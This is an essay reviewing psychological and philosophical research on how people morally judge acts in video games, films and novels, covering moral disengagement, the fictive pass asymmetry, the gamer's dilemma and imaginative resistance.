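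Shafer, a communication researcher at Baylor University, gave each student one of three scenarios and about fifteen minutes to play. In "No Russian", they could shoot everyone at the airport, shoot only the guards who were trying to kill them, or not shoot at all. In a Fallout 3 quest, they could defuse an atom bomb in the middle of a town or set it off for more money. In another, they could kidnap a baby whose blood holds the cure for a disease, or leave her with her father, who says he can make the cure safely. Shafer counted a choice as evil if it killed or endangered innocent people. Of the 83 players in the analysis, 49 (59%) made the good choice and 34 (41%) the evil one.

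A majority of players spared the innocent, even though the evil option sometimes brought a better reward, but a large minority didn't. Players then wrote two or three sentences explaining their choice. Shafer classed 41 of them as morally activated, because they said their choice was right, and 42 as morally disengaged, because they gave one of Bandura's excuses or said it was just a game. "Just a game" was the most common excuse. Of the activated players, 34 made the good choice, compared with 15 of the disengaged players.

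Shafer's method almost guarantees this result, so it supports moral disengagement less strongly than it appears to. Someone who has just blown up a town is more likely to write that she was following the mission or that it was only a game than that it was the right thing to do, and Shafer's scheme counts either of those excuses as disengagement. He acknowledges that players may not have thought of any reason until he asked for one.

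The findings on enjoyment are a bigger problem for Hartmann. In his model, designers supply excuses because guilt would spoil the fun, but Shafer's players enjoyed themselves about equally whether they had been good (5.35 on a scale from 0 to 10) or evil (5.62). In Hartmann and Vorderer's own results, some disengagement cues increased enjoyment and others reduced it. Guilt this mild may not spoil a game much. Hartmann also allows that some people might enjoy doing something that feels wrong because they know it doesn't matter.

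### Nothing to disengage from

Kjeldgaard-Christiansen (2019), in *A Conceptual Critique of the Use of Moral Disengagement Theory*, objects to the whole approach. His article, in the game studies journal *Eludamos*, opens with an account, which he then admits is false, of his reaction to playing Left 4 Dead, a game in which four survivors fight their way through a city full of zombies. In this account, he almost recognizes that it is wrong to kill these living creatures, but his conscience is eased because they look like mindless monsters. He argues that the zombies really are mindless in the world of the game and that shooting them is self-defense. He never felt any moral concern for them, so he had none to disengage.

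Kjeldgaard-Christiansen's argument depends on the idea that moral disengagement requires a gap between what a person is doing and how he represents it to himself. For example, someone who believes that stealing is wrong but wants to steal a phone may hide the theft from himself by thinking that the company is too rich to notice. A person who fights back against a killer about to strike has no need to misrepresent anything. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen argues that the same holds for a soldier in a game who storms a torture camp, because there is no truer version of the story in which the guards are innocent.

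Hartmann could answer that the truer version is simply that the player is enjoying violence. But Kjeldgaard-Christiansen has a good reply. If players respond to virtual characters as if they were real, as Hartmann says, they should respond to the torture and the alien invasion in the same way. It makes little sense to take the shooting seriously but dismiss the reason for it as an excuse.

He also offers simpler explanations for many of the features that Hartmann and colleagues counted as disengagement cues. The captain says "take out" because that is how soldiers talk. The companions in Left 4 Dead, which they counted as a cue for diffusing responsibility, are arguably the only thing in the game that engages a player's conscience, since she has to decide whether to risk the group to save one of them. Bodies disappear because displaying them uses memory, and in the PC version they stay longer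 if the player chooses better graphics. If players needed designers to hide the consequences of violence, games should have become less bloody over the years, but they have become bloodier.

The critique offers another explanation for the experiments' results. Players who defend a torture camp feel guiltier than those who attack it as UN soldiers. Hartmann takes this to show that the attackers' guilt has been suppressed. But anyone who judges the two sides by everyday standards would expect the same result, because defending a torture camp is wrong and liberating one isn't. Shafer's coding has the same problem. He classed players as disengaged if they said they had shot people who were shooting at them, which is usually an ordinary moral justification.

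Hartmann's 2017 article, which Kjeldgaard-Christiansen had read, partly answers the objection. Following Bandura, Hartmann writes that few people condemn violence absolutely and that most judge it by the circumstances. This explains how a good cause can make violence acceptable to a player, but accepting it means conceding much of the objection, because a player whose own standards permit violence in a good cause has no need to disengage from them.

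His argument is stronger where a game hides something that is true within its own story. A human soldier in a shooter has a past and perhaps a family, and he suffers when shot. When the designers make him one of fifty identical figures who drop silently at long range, the player sees little of this. This is much closer to what Bandura meant. Hartmann, Toz and Brandon tested it by telling some players about their targets' jobs and families. Those players felt guiltier, although nothing they learned made the targets more innocent. But Hartmann and Vorderer found that distorting the consequences had no effect, so not every omission protects the player from guilt.

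Kjeldgaard-Christiansen does think some play is amoral. In Halo 3's multiplayer mode, players care about their team winning rather than the story, and they treat the figures on the screen as game pieces. Asking them whether they feel bad about shooting the other team would be like asking a player of the board game Risk whether she feels bad about invading a country. He argues that moral disengagement can't explain this attitude, because these players aren't making excuses. The attitude resembles the way of seeing that Grizzard thinks players may acquire with practice.

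### Is guilt a verdict?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns how players feel about what they did, not how they judge it, and the two can differ. A careful driver who hits a child's dog may feel terrible for weeks while knowing that she did nothing wrong. Hartmann's own model implies the same about players, since in it they feel as if they have hurt someone while knowing that they haven't. A player who learns about a man's family before shooting him might feel worse but judge the act no differently.

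Others tie guilt more closely to judgment. Huang-Isherwood and Peña describe it as a reflective emotion that requires a person to recognize that she has broken a rule. If they are right, a player who feels guilty has already made some kind of judgment. But judgment isn't enough for guilt, because people feel guilty only about what they regard as their own doing.

In *How Do Video Games Elicit Guilt in Players?* (Ahn, Grizzard and Lee, 2021), 101 participants played the same seven-minute scene from Heavy Rain, a game about the hunt for a serial killer. In the scene, a man named Scott Shelby questions a victim's mother until she cries. Before playing, half the participants read that Shelby was a private detective working for a victim's family. The other half read that he was the killer, posing as a detective to cover his tracks. The second group rated him much worse, at 2.17 on a scale from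 1 (bad) to 7 (good), compared with 5.18 in the first group.

The worse players thought of Shelby, the guiltier they felt, as one would expect if guilt follows moral judgment. They also felt guiltier the more they saw his actions as their own. But players who thought badly of him were less willing to see his actions as theirs, which reduced their guilt. Overall, the backstory's indirect effect on guilt, through players' opinion of Shelby, was not statistically significant. A player can therefore condemn what her character does and feel little guilt, because she doesn't see it as her own action.

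The usual questionnaire doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Grizzard's team, like Huang-Isherwood and Peña, asked players how much they felt regret, felt sorry about something they had done, and felt as if they had done something wrong. Only the last of these three items is close to a moral judgment, and the researchers average it with the other two. A player's score can therefore rise because she regrets choosing the wrong weapon, or fall because she thinks she did nothing wrong herself, even if she considers her character a monster.

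## The view that the standard is the same and the thing judged changes

Public judgments of games can look inconsistent. In Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas, players can deal drugs and kill passers-by, but most major stores stopped selling the game because of a sex scene. Sabo and Giner-Sorolla recount that in 2005 players found the deleted scene in the game's code and could use it to have fully clothed, consensual sex.

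A third view is that people keep their everyday moral standard in games, but a game changes what there is to judge. Killing is terrible mainly because of what it does to the victim, and a game has no victim. The act may still suggest something about the person who enjoys it. Condemnation should therefore fall most for acts that people condemn because they harm somebody else. The findings count against the other two views. If play suspended ordinary morality, neither the killing nor the sex should have mattered, and if people carried their everyday verdicts into games, the killing should have mattered far more.

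The invented weights from the punch example, 0.8 for harm and 0.4 for character, show how this could work. Suppose a harm violation scores 6 for harm and 4 for character, as the real punch did, and a purity violation scores 0 and 10. In real life, their total wrongness is 6.4 and 4.0. If fiction removes the harm and halves the evidence about character, the totals fall to 0.8 and 2.0. The harm violation is now the milder of the two, although neither weight has changed.

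There is some evidence that people's judgments of impure acts depend more on character than their judgments of harmful acts do. Rottman and Young (2019) cite research in which people attributed harmful acts to the situation and impure acts to lasting traits. Chakroff, Russell and colleagues (2017) report that participants saw people who did harm as cruel and people who did impure things as perverse. A player who punches a computer-controlled character has hurt nobody, so it is hard to call him cruel. But perversity is about what a person enjoys, and a player can enjoy an impure act on a screen.

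San Andreas is an awkward example because few people condemn consensual sex in real life. Sabo and Giner-Sorolla suggest that people may have objected to the public display of something sacred, or worried about children seeing it. A better test would use acts that people also condemn outside games.

### Five experiments on the fictive pass

Sabo and Giner-Sorolla compared real acts with the same acts imagined, watched in a film or played in a video game. They predicted that fiction would excuse harm violations more than purity violations, which they called a "fictive pass asymmetry". Participants judged the person who did the imagining, watching or playing, not the character on the screen. The experiments therefore compare a man who throws a punch in a bar with a man who throws one in a video game, but they can't show whether readers hold a fictional character to everyday standards.

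In the first experiment, 250 psychology students in southern England each judged nine short stories, some real and some imagined or watched. The harm violations included lying on a CV and getting a job ahead of better-qualified people, and the purity violations included consensual incest between siblings. Fiction reduced condemnation of the harm violations much more than of the purity violations. It also did little or nothing to reduce condemnation of acts that were unhealthy but not very immoral, such as eating spoiled food. This fits the prediction, because eating spoiled food harms no one else, so making it fictional removes no other victim.

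The students saw real and fictional stories side by side, which may have encouraged them to compare the two. In the other four experiments, participants recruited online in the United States each judged a single story. The means below come from Sabo's doctoral thesis, *The fictive pass asymmetry* (2016). Scores run from 1 to 7, and higher scores mean more condemnation.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Harm: real | Harm: fictional | Purity: real | Purity: fictional |
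|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 271 | 5.46 | 3.25 | 2.77 | 2.66 |
| 3 | 319 | 5.00 | 3.39 | 4.00 | 3.49 |
| 4 | 348 | 5.57 | 2.61 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| 5 | 484 | 5.25 | 2.04 | 4.12 | 2.98 |

The sample size in Experiment 2 is uncertain. The article manuscript gives 375 people in its abstract and 357 in its methods section, which looks like two swapped digits. In the thesis, Sabo reports recruiting 360 people and keeping 271 after an attention check, and the statistical tests there fit 271. The two versions also differ on real harm in Experiment 4, where the article gives 4.92 and the thesis gives 5.57. With either figure, harm violations got a much larger pass.

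Experiment 2's scores combine moral judgments with anger and disgust, while the other rows show judgments of the act alone. The pass for harm rose from 1.61 points in Experiment 3 to 2.96 in Experiment 4. Both experiments used the same stories, but the questions were reworded, which may explain the increase.

Rottman and Young summarize the research as showing that people judge a fictional purity violation to be nearly as bad as a real one. This fits Experiments 2 and 3, where the drop in condemnation was not statistically significant, but it is too strong for Experiment 5, where the drop was more than a point. Purity violations do get a fictive pass, though a smaller one than other violations get.

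### Unequal starting points

In all four of these experiments, people condemned real harm violations more than real purity violations, so the harm ratings had more room to fall. The problem is worst in Experiment 2, where one of the purity violations was a 19-year-old man's consensual relationship with a 72-year-old woman, which many people would not call wrong. Real purity violations there scored only 2.77 on a scale with a minimum of 1, so their ratings couldn't fall much, which is known as a floor effect.

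Sabo and Giner-Sorolla reanalyzed the data without the responses below 2 and still found the asymmetry, though it was about half as strong. This helps only a little, because it excludes the people who objected least, who may differ from the rest in other ways. The later experiments are more convincing. The researchers pretested their stories to find acts that people considered about equally wrong. The real acts still received unequal ratings in the experiments, but real purity violations now scored about 4, which left plenty of room for a drop.

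Fiction might reduce every moral rating by the same percentage. Harm violations would then lose more points than purity violations simply because they started higher. But their ratings would still be higher than those for purity violations, whereas in Experiments 4 and 5 they ended up lower, at 2.04 against 2.98 in Experiment 5. The harm ratings were also close to the bottom of the scale, which would tend to hide the asymmetry rather than create it. Sabo and Giner-Sorolla caution, however, that most of their experiments did not show that people judged fictional purity violations more harshly than fictional harm.

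### Anger falls more than disgust

Sabo illustrates the difference between anger and disgust with the example of a boy who leaves fake vomit on the kitchen floor. His father is disgusted, and angry with the dog. When the father discovers that the vomit is rubber, his anger disappears, but he may still feel a little queasy as he picks it up.

Participants reacted to Sam similarly. Sabo combined four of his experiments in a meta-analysis and found that fiction reduced anger at harm violations by 1.27 points, but anger at purity violations by only 0.16. Disgust fell by 0.62 points for harm and 0.37 for purity, but the difference between these drops was not reliable, so the asymmetry appeared mainly in anger.

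We would expect this if anger depends on someone having been wronged. Sabo and Giner-Sorolla suggest that the remaining disgust may be a response to Sam's character. The emotions are not a fully independent check, though, because in Experiments 3 and 4 the researchers had chosen harm stories that made people more angry than disgusted and purity stories that made them more disgusted than angry.

### What people inferred about Sam

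Experiment 4 tested two reasons why someone might object to Sam's taste in fiction. It might show that he is already a bad person, or it might corrupt him and lead him to do the same thing in real life. Sabo and Giner-Sorolla used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect is explained by another variable, and found that both judgments helped explain the asymmetry. With both controlled for, real and fictional purity violations no longer differed in wrongness. Harm violations were still judged 1.28 points less wrong in fiction, presumably because fictional harm has no real victim.

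In Experiment 5, the man who hurt somebody only in fiction was rated better on traits such as warmth and fairness than the man who did it in real life. The man with impure tastes was rated no better when he indulged them only in fiction. So fiction removes the victim and also weakens the evidence about character, more for harm than for impurity. One possible reason is that games about punching people are more common than games about having sex with a frozen chicken, so choosing the chicken game reveals more about a person. If so, the difference between harm and impurity should shrink for purity violations that are common in fiction.

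When the act was fictional, people gave lower ratings of Sam's desire to do it in real life. The drop was about the same for both kinds of act, so perceived desire did not explain the asymmetry. People seem to have thought worse of Sam for enjoying the idea of sex with a chicken, whether or not they believed he would try it.

The same people made all these judgments at the same time. A mediation analysis therefore can't rule out that somebody who found the chicken story revolting first decided it was wrong and then rated Sam worse on everything else.

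Experiment 5 comes closest to separating a change in the standard from a change in the thing judged, because it included ratings of harm to other people. The figures come from Sabo's thesis.

| Drop from real to fictional | Harm violations | Purity violations |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived harm to other people | 3.14 | 0.97 |
| Wrongness of the act | 3.21 | 1.14 |

For both kinds of act, condemnation fell by about as much as perceived harm did. This is roughly what would happen if people cared about harm as much as before but saw less of it. The result doesn't prove that explanation, because these are group averages and judgments of character changed too. The experiment also couldn't show whether the same harm counts for less in fiction, since participants saw almost no harm to others in any of the fictional versions.

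### Imagined, watched or played

In Sabo's meta-analysis of four experiments, the size of the fictive pass depended on the medium. The table shows by how many points each kind of fiction lowered wrongness ratings.

| | Imagined | Watched in a film | Played in a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm violations | 1.87 | 3.11 | 2.72 |
| Purity violations | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.49 |

Compared with real acts, condemnation fell more for harm than for impurity in films, games and imagination, and the difference was largest for films. Condemnation of harm fell least when Sam imagined it. This fits an explanation based on character, because a daydream is entirely Sam's own work, whereas a film or game contains things that somebody else chose. The results for purity are harder to explain. Condemnation fell more when Sam played an impure act than when he watched one, although playing would seem to involve him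 more.

All the evidence comes from Britain and the United States. Sabo and Giner-Sorolla note that Scandinavian film ratings give more weight to violence relative to sex than American ones do. People elsewhere might show a smaller asymmetry.

### The gamer's dilemma

In 2009 the philosopher Morgan Luck turned a similar difference in people's reactions into a puzzle, the gamer's dilemma. Ulbricht (2023) presents it as three claims that each seem plausible but can't all be true:

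1. Virtual murder is morally permissible.
2. Virtual child molestation is morally forbidden.
3. In computer games, there is no relevant moral difference between them.

Philosophers mostly want to know which claim in the gamer's dilemma to give up. In *Framing the Gamer's Dilemma*, Hemmingsen (2024) treats the source of the intuitions as a separate, empirical question. But the philosophers' replies also suggest what people may be responding to. Montefiore and colleagues sort these replies into attempts to resolve, dissolve or resist the dilemma.

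Those who resolve the dilemma deny the third claim by arguing that virtual murder and virtual molestation differ morally. One suggestion is that virtual molestation is more likely to lead to real wrongdoing. Another, from Coghlan and Cox, is that a player who commits virtual molestation ought to feel repugnance at herself, but a player who commits virtual murder need not. Montefiore and Luck examine this argument in *The repugnant resolution*, and Coghlan (2025) connects this self-repugnance with integrity in *Integrity and the Gamer's Dilemma*. These proposals resemble people's two objections to Sam, which concerned what his tastes might lead to and what they revealed about him.

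Those who dissolve the gamer's dilemma reject its intuitions as too crude. Ali (2015), in *A new solution to the gamer's dilemma*, argues that some virtual murders are impermissible and some acts of virtual molestation are permissible, depending on how the game presents them. Ramirez (2020), in *How to (dis)solve the Gamer's Dilemma*, thinks it matters whether a simulation feels real to the player, not only what it depicts. Luck himself has described a case where context matters. Bob works for a government board that rates games, and he commits virtual molestation only because his job requires him to play the game. Most people would probably not blame him, which makes sense if they object to the kind of person who would choose to play it.

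Those who resist the dilemma doubt that the intuitions reflect a moral difference. People may find virtual molestation in terrible taste and mistake their distaste for a moral judgment.

The harm-purity distinction doesn't resolve the dilemma by itself, because murder and molestation both have victims in real life and neither has one in a game. To explain why people readily accept only the virtual murder, a defender of the constant standard has to appeal to the player's moral character. A player may kill someone in a game to finish a mission or because that person is in the way. It is much harder to think of an innocent reason for wanting to act out a sexual assault.

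### Testing the dilemma

Young (2016), in *Resolving the Gamer's Dilemma*, writes that most gamers, and most people in general, would not find virtual pedophilia at all acceptable. Formosa, Montefiore and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical investigation of the Gamer's Dilemma*, tested whether people have the intuitions that philosophers ascribe to them. They varied whether an imaginary video game scene showed murder or molestation, whether the victim was an adult or a child, and how realistic the game was. Participants judged murder and molestation significantly differently, and realism affected their judgments in most conditions.

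The victim's age made no significant difference in most conditions, which is surprising because Luck's dilemma is about children. If participants had been judging the harm inside the story, they would probably have judged the act worse when the victim was a child. They may instead have been judging the player, and thought that wanting to act out any sexual assault was bad enough, whatever the victim's age.

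Montefiore and colleagues used their scenes about Casey to test whether the difference occurs only in games. On a scale from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable), their 682 participants rated murder 4.14 on average and sexual assault 2.90. They rated murder as more acceptable in all four media, including novels.

An average of 4.14 is barely above the midpoint, so it gives only weak support to the claim that people think virtual murder is fine. But the scene was harsher than most killings in games, because the stranger screams and begs Casey to stop, and no mission or enemy justifies the attack. The researchers also didn't ask about real murder or real sexual assault, so their results can't show how much more leniently people judged either act because it was virtual.

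### Why control matters

Acceptability ratings differed more by whether participants controlled Casey than by whether Casey committed murder or sexual assault. Ratings averaged 4.30 for films and novels, which give the audience little control, and 2.74 for video games and choose-your-own-adventure books, in which the player or reader decides what Casey does. That is a difference of 1.56 points, compared with 1.24 between murder and sexual assault.

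The participant's own part in the attack changes across the four media. Harm to a victim can't explain the difference in people's judgments, because the stranger suffers the same attack in all four and no real person suffers in any of them. A blanket rule that fiction doesn't count can't explain it either, since all four are fiction.

People found the act no more acceptable in adventure books than in video games, so the bad reputation of games is not a good explanation either. When people could only watch or read, pictures and sound made the act less acceptable in films than in novels. Pictures and sound made no significant difference when people were in control.

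The reasons participants gave followed the same pattern. In games and adventure books, 60% gave reasons against what they had done and 30% gave reasons in its favor. In films and novels, the figures were 27% and 58%. One participant said that having to choose an action herself was very different from an author having a character do it.

Outside fiction, most people would also blame a man who starts a fight more than one who watches it. Choosing an act makes a person responsible for it, and may also reveal more about their character than watching does. The study can't show whether responsibility or character explains the effect of control, but both are ordinary moral considerations, so the effect gives no reason to think that people use a special standard for fiction. It does suggest that a model with only harm and character is too simple.

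When Montefiore and colleagues asked more general questions about each medium, the gap between murder and sexual assault was wider in media where people had control. An explanation based on character would predict this, because choosing to commit sexual assault reveals more about a person than happening to watch a scene of it. But the researchers did not report the same pattern for the detailed scenes with Casey.

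### Is purity a separate kind of wrong?

Sabo calls purity "a nebulous concept". Psychologists have applied the term to disgusting acts, acts that stain the soul and abnormal uses of the body. If the category is only a collection of things people find revolting, an asymmetry between harm and purity doesn't explain much.

Kurt Gray and other psychologists hold that people who condemn a harmless act have assumed a victim, which would make purity violations harm violations too. Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla, in *Anger, disgust and presumption of harm in reaction to taboo breaking behaviours*, found that people do presume harm to others in taboo acts, even when the story describes them as harmless. But they think people presume this harm after the fact, so the condemnation may come first.

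In the social distancing experiments, Rosenfeld and Tomiyama found that perceived impurity added to condemnation beyond the effect of perceived harm. This suggests that, at least in that case, judgments about purity are not simply judgments about harm.

Sabo and Giner-Sorolla designed Experiment 5 to test the asymmetry in a way that did not depend on who is right. Their earlier stories had been chosen by whether they aroused anger or disgust. This time, 128 people rated forty new stories for how wrong the act was and how much it harmed other people, and the researchers picked four that were rated about equally wrong. Two involved harm to others (a punch in the face, and a loud remark about how fat a woman looks in her jeans) and two did not (sex with a frozen chicken, and membership of a society whose members donate their bodies for the others to eat after they die). The asymmetry appeared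 again, so one can say, without using the word "purity", that fiction excuses harm to other people more than it excuses other wrongs.

Described this way, the result is compatible with Gray's account. Dungan, Chakroff and Young (2017) found in *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts* that judgments of purity violations depend more on harm to the self than judgments of harm violations do. Fiction can't remove harm to the self as easily as harm to others. The man Sam punches in a game isn't real, but people may still think Sam damages himself by enjoying what he imagines. In Experiment 5, perceived harm to the self or nature from purity violations fell only from 3.84 to 2.72 in fiction, while perceived harm to other people from harm violations fell from 4.91 to 1.77.

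## Does calling a story fiction change the verdict on the same act?

Throwing a punch and playing a game about punching are different acts, so Sabo and Giner-Sorolla's results don't show how fiction by itself affects a verdict. A cleaner test is to give everyone the same story and tell half of them that it happened and the other half that it was made up. If the two halves judge the character differently, the label must be the cause, because the act is identical.

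The three positions predict different results. If fiction suspends ordinary morality, people should condemn a murderer much less once they hear that he is invented. If audiences bring ordinary morality with them, as Hartmann says players do, the murder should still trouble them, but they should justify the murderer's conduct a little more readily because they can use the fiction label as an excuse. If the standard stays the same and only the thing judged changes, people should condemn the murder almost as much, since he still kills people within the story. But because sympathy with an invented killer wrongs nobody, they might find it more acceptable to take his side.

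### A murderer's confession, real or acted

In February 2010 Russell Williams, a senior officer in the Royal Canadian Air Force, confessed to murder in a police interview. Thompson, Teasdale and colleagues (2023), in *Does believing something to be fiction allow a form of moral licencing*, cut the recording to 25 minutes and showed it to people one at a time. It shows only Williams and a detective, who calmly presents evidence until Williams confesses. Some viewers heard beforehand that the interview was real. Others read that it came from a web series whose actors improvised in front of fixed cameras, and received a cast list.

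The main analysis compares 44 people who were told the footage was real with 42 who were told it was acted and later said they had believed it. In the table, scores run from 1 to 7, and *p* is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the label had no effect.

| Response to Williams | Told it was real | Told it was acted | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification with him | 2.87 | 3.36 | 0.039 |
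| Moral approval | 3.53 | 3.60 | 0.841 |
| Disgust | 5.42 | 5.55 | 0.747 |
| Anger | 4.38 | 4.81 | 0.281 |

Viewers who thought Williams was a character found it somewhat easier to see things from his side, but they didn't condemn him any less and felt, if anything, slightly more disgust and anger. Both groups blamed the murders on his personality to about the same degree (6.00 and 5.81). The two groups differed much less in their reactions than Cecchinato suggests in writing that audiences who sympathize with Tony Soprano would feel only contempt for a real-life Tony.

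Thompson and colleagues write that viewers identified with Williams more without necessarily approving of what he did. This is more accurate than their earlier statement that moral licensing plays a role both in viewers' willingness to identify with a fictional character and in their willingness to approve of his actions. The approval scores differ by 0.07 points, which does not support the claim about approval. The approval measure is also imprecise because it covers Williams's behavior in the interview as well as the crime. This probably explains why a man confessing to murder scored about 3.5 out of 7, since some viewers may have approved of his confessing.

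The rise in identification is fragile. Of the 79 people who were told the footage was acted, 37 suspected that it was real, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. People who see through a cover story may be more attentive or more suspicious than people who accept it, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than the label. According to the article, the excluded viewers averaged 3.11 on identification. Including them brings the average for people told the footage was acted to 3.24 and shrinks the gap from the other group from 0.49 to 0.37 points. By my rough calculation, the smaller gap has a *p* of about 0.08, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

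Even the people who believed the video was fictional weren't very sure. When asked how strongly they had believed this while watching, they averaged 49.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 14.4 for the other group.

The number of measures is another reason for caution. The main results include twenty comparisons between the two groups, and chance alone would make about one of them significant. The three significant differences were in identification, enjoyment and attention, and the last two were lower among people who thought they were watching actors. One further result favors a real effect on identification. Among people who thought they were watching actors, those who were more absorbed in the video identified more with Williams, and this link was much weaker among people who thought the interview was real.

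An experiment with about forty people per group is more likely to miss than detect an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, so there could be a modest effect despite the unchanged verdicts. The approval scores are compatible with anything from a drop of about half a point to a rise of about 0.7. But they are hard to reconcile with a shift as large as the one in Sabo and Giner-Sorolla's online experiments, where condemnation of harm fell by at least 1.6 points. The questions differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that most of that drop came from judging a different act.

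Viewers also rated how moral it is to identify with murderers in general. Those who believed they had watched actors thought it more acceptable to identify with a fictional murderer (4.38) than with a real one (3.83). This is what we would expect if people judge a killer's conduct separately from an audience's. But viewers who thought the interview was real made no such distinction (4.11 against 4.25), and a constant standard doesn't explain why.

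### Excusing an embezzler and an SS officer

*The role of moral disengagement in the enjoyment of real and fictional characters* (Krakowiak and Tsay, 2011) describes a larger experiment with a milder wrongdoer. In it, 312 students read a short story, introduced as either a "true story" or "fiction", about Craig, who is trying to climb Mount Everest. He helps a stranded climber, but he has embezzled money and leaves a companion behind. Readers then rated their agreement with statements such as "Craig was morally justified in all his actions" and that embezzling from a company doesn't really hurt anyone. The researchers treated agreement as moral disengagement, but it is also close to a verdict on what Craig did.

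They expected readers of the fiction version to make more excuses for him. Those readers made slightly fewer, though the difference wasn't significant. Readers had noticed the label, since agreement that the story was true averaged 2.56 out of 7 in the fiction group and 4.56 in the other. Excuses also could have increased, because the average score was only 2.34 out of 7. The study had more than three times as many people as the main analysis of the Williams experiment, so it is better evidence that the label has little effect.

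Krakowiak and Tsay suggest that people reading for pleasure may not stop to ask whether the consequences were real, and that a news report might have produced a different result. Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017) provide some support for this in *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*. They gave 1,742 people a story labelled as based on either true or fictional events and found no differences in how people read it, but they did not test moral verdicts.

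One experiment did find that readers made more excuses for a character when they thought he was fictional. De Jonge, Demichelis and colleagues (*Operationalizing perpetrator studies*, 2022) gave 104 people passages from *The Kindly Ones*, Jonathan Littell's novel written as an SS officer's memoirs. Half thought they were reading a novel and half an autobiography. Moral disengagement averaged 3.76 for the novel and 3.41 for the autobiography, according to de Jonge's *Limits of Empathy*. The difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049).

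Calling the text a novel did not detectably increase empathy with the officer, which was 4.25 for the novel and 4.18 for the autobiography. The researchers did find an indirect effect. The fiction label raised disengagement by about 0.35 points, and each extra point of disengagement went with about 0.54 more points of empathy, which multiply to an indirect effect of 0.19. But the link between disengagement and empathy is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign readers to excuse the officer. Readers who already felt for him may have looked for excuses afterwards.

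The choice of book also makes this a weak test of how people judge an act that hurt nobody. Cecchinato sets aside "mixed cases", fictions about real people and events, because audiences may be responding to the real part. Readers who are told the memoirs are fiction learn that the officer was invented, but they still know that the Holocaust happened and that most of the victims in the book were real.

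In a later experiment comparing fiction with biography, de Jonge found that the label had no effect on readers' empathy, appreciation of the story or moral disengagement. Readers excused more when they found a story realistic, the opposite of what we would expect if "it's only a story" were the main excuse. De Jonge (2024), in *Fiction reading and the moral shift*, nonetheless concludes that literature gives people a place to suspend their moral values. Her experiments better fit another of her conclusions, that readers feel for immoral characters when they come to see the characters' actions as acceptable.

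*'She Had No Say'* (de Jonge, 2026) examines how they come to see it that way. Three reading groups in Belgium, 22 people in all, read and discussed a short story by the Danish writer Tove Ditlevsen. They drew heavily on their own lives when they excused a character. One reader defended a wife who did nothing about her husband's conduct by recalling her own strict home and years at boarding school. After that upbringing, she too might have entered a marriage where she had to obey, and someone might defend a neighbor in the same way. The study didn't compare the story with a true one, but it gives no sign that these readers had put their ordinary moral reasoning aside.

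The label experiments count most heavily against the idea that fiction suspends morality, which predicts a large drop in condemnation. Moral disengagement does only slightly better, because the rise in excuses it predicts appeared in only one of three experiments. The idea that people apply a constant standard predicts unchanged verdicts, which researchers mostly found, but small or badly run experiments also tend to find no difference. Unchanged verdicts could also mean that people simply react to invented murderers as they would to real ones. The rise in identification with Williams would help distinguish this reaction from a constant standard if the evidence for that rise were stronger.

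### Misconduct in a fantasy world

Stories can also differ in genre while being equally fictional. Ruedinger's master's thesis, *The effect of fantasy context on moral action and judgment* (2019), used realistic and fantastical versions of an interactive story about competing for a job straight out of college. At seven points the reader chose what to do next, and one option was always to wrong somebody for personal gain.

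Among undergraduates, men took the immoral option more often in the fantasy version than in the realistic one, but women didn't. In an older sample recruited online, genre made no difference to people's choices. The difference among the male undergraduates may well be chance, since it didn't appear in the other sample, although the older participants were also further from the situation in the story. A third group judged a character who always took the immoral option, and they considered his misconduct worse in the realistic version.

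Since both versions were fiction, fictionality can't explain why people judged the realistic one more harshly. They may have thought the same offence matters less in a fantasy world, pictured less harm there, or been less sure how that world works and what its people expect of one another. Earlier research had found that readers carry more facts from real life into story worlds that resemble it, and they may do the same with facts about who gets hurt and how badly. Ruedinger would have needed ratings of harm to tell these explanations apart.

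In all three studies, the people who were more absorbed in the story chose fewer immoral acts or judged them more harshly. This is evidence against the view that people leave morality behind when they enter a fictional world, because the most absorbed readers should then have been the most lenient. But the finding is only a correlation, and conscientious people may simply read more carefully.

### When readers refuse to go along

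An author can make readers accept dragons with a single sentence, but has much more trouble making them accept that a cruel act was right. David Hume made a similar point in 1757, writing that readers easily forgive an old book for mistaken beliefs about the world but find it hard to enjoy one that approves of conduct they consider vicious. Kendall Walton revived the puzzle in 1994, and Tamar Gendler made it widely known in 2000 as "imaginative resistance".

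Philosophers' standard example of imaginative resistance is a line of fiction saying that Giselda "did the right thing" in killing her baby because it was a girl. Most readers will accept that Giselda killed the baby and that she thought she was right, but they resist the claim that she was right, even in the story. Richard Moran, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance*, instead asks readers to suppose that the murder in *Macbeth* was unfortunate only because it kept Macbeth awake.

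Walton suspected that readers can't fully understand what it would be like for a story's claim that a wrongful killing was right to be true. Whether an act is wrong depends on other facts about it, such as who died and why, and an author who leaves those facts unchanged can't make the act right just by saying it is. Gendler put more weight on readers' unwillingness to accept the claim. They may sense that the author wants them to take the same view of real killings, and refuse.

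Either explanation counts against the view that fiction suspends ordinary morality. If it did, readers should let an author set the moral rules as freely as she sets the laws of physics. Instead, they come closer to following a principle that Friend proposes for stories in general in *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds*, that whatever is true in reality is also true in a story unless the work excludes it. Under this principle, murder is wrong in a novel by default, and the novelist doesn't have to say so.

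This resistance may not be specific to morality, however. Weatherson (2004), in *Morality, Fiction, and Possibility*, points out that readers also resist some claims with no moral content, such as a story that describes a five-pointed leaf and then calls it oval. On this view, an author can't make Giselda's act right, for much the same reason that she can't make the leaf oval. The resistance would then come from how words like "right" work, and would be little evidence of how strongly readers feel about infanticide. But readers would still be using "right" in its everyday sense, which the amoralist denies.

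People also vary a great deal. The post *Empirically investigating imaginative resistance: Many questions and a few answers* reports that when researchers describe imaginative resistance, some people reply "I can imagine anything" and others don't want to think about it at all. In *Measuring the unimaginable*, Black and Barnes developed a questionnaire to measure such differences. An average could therefore hide some readers who do set aside their morality when they read fiction.

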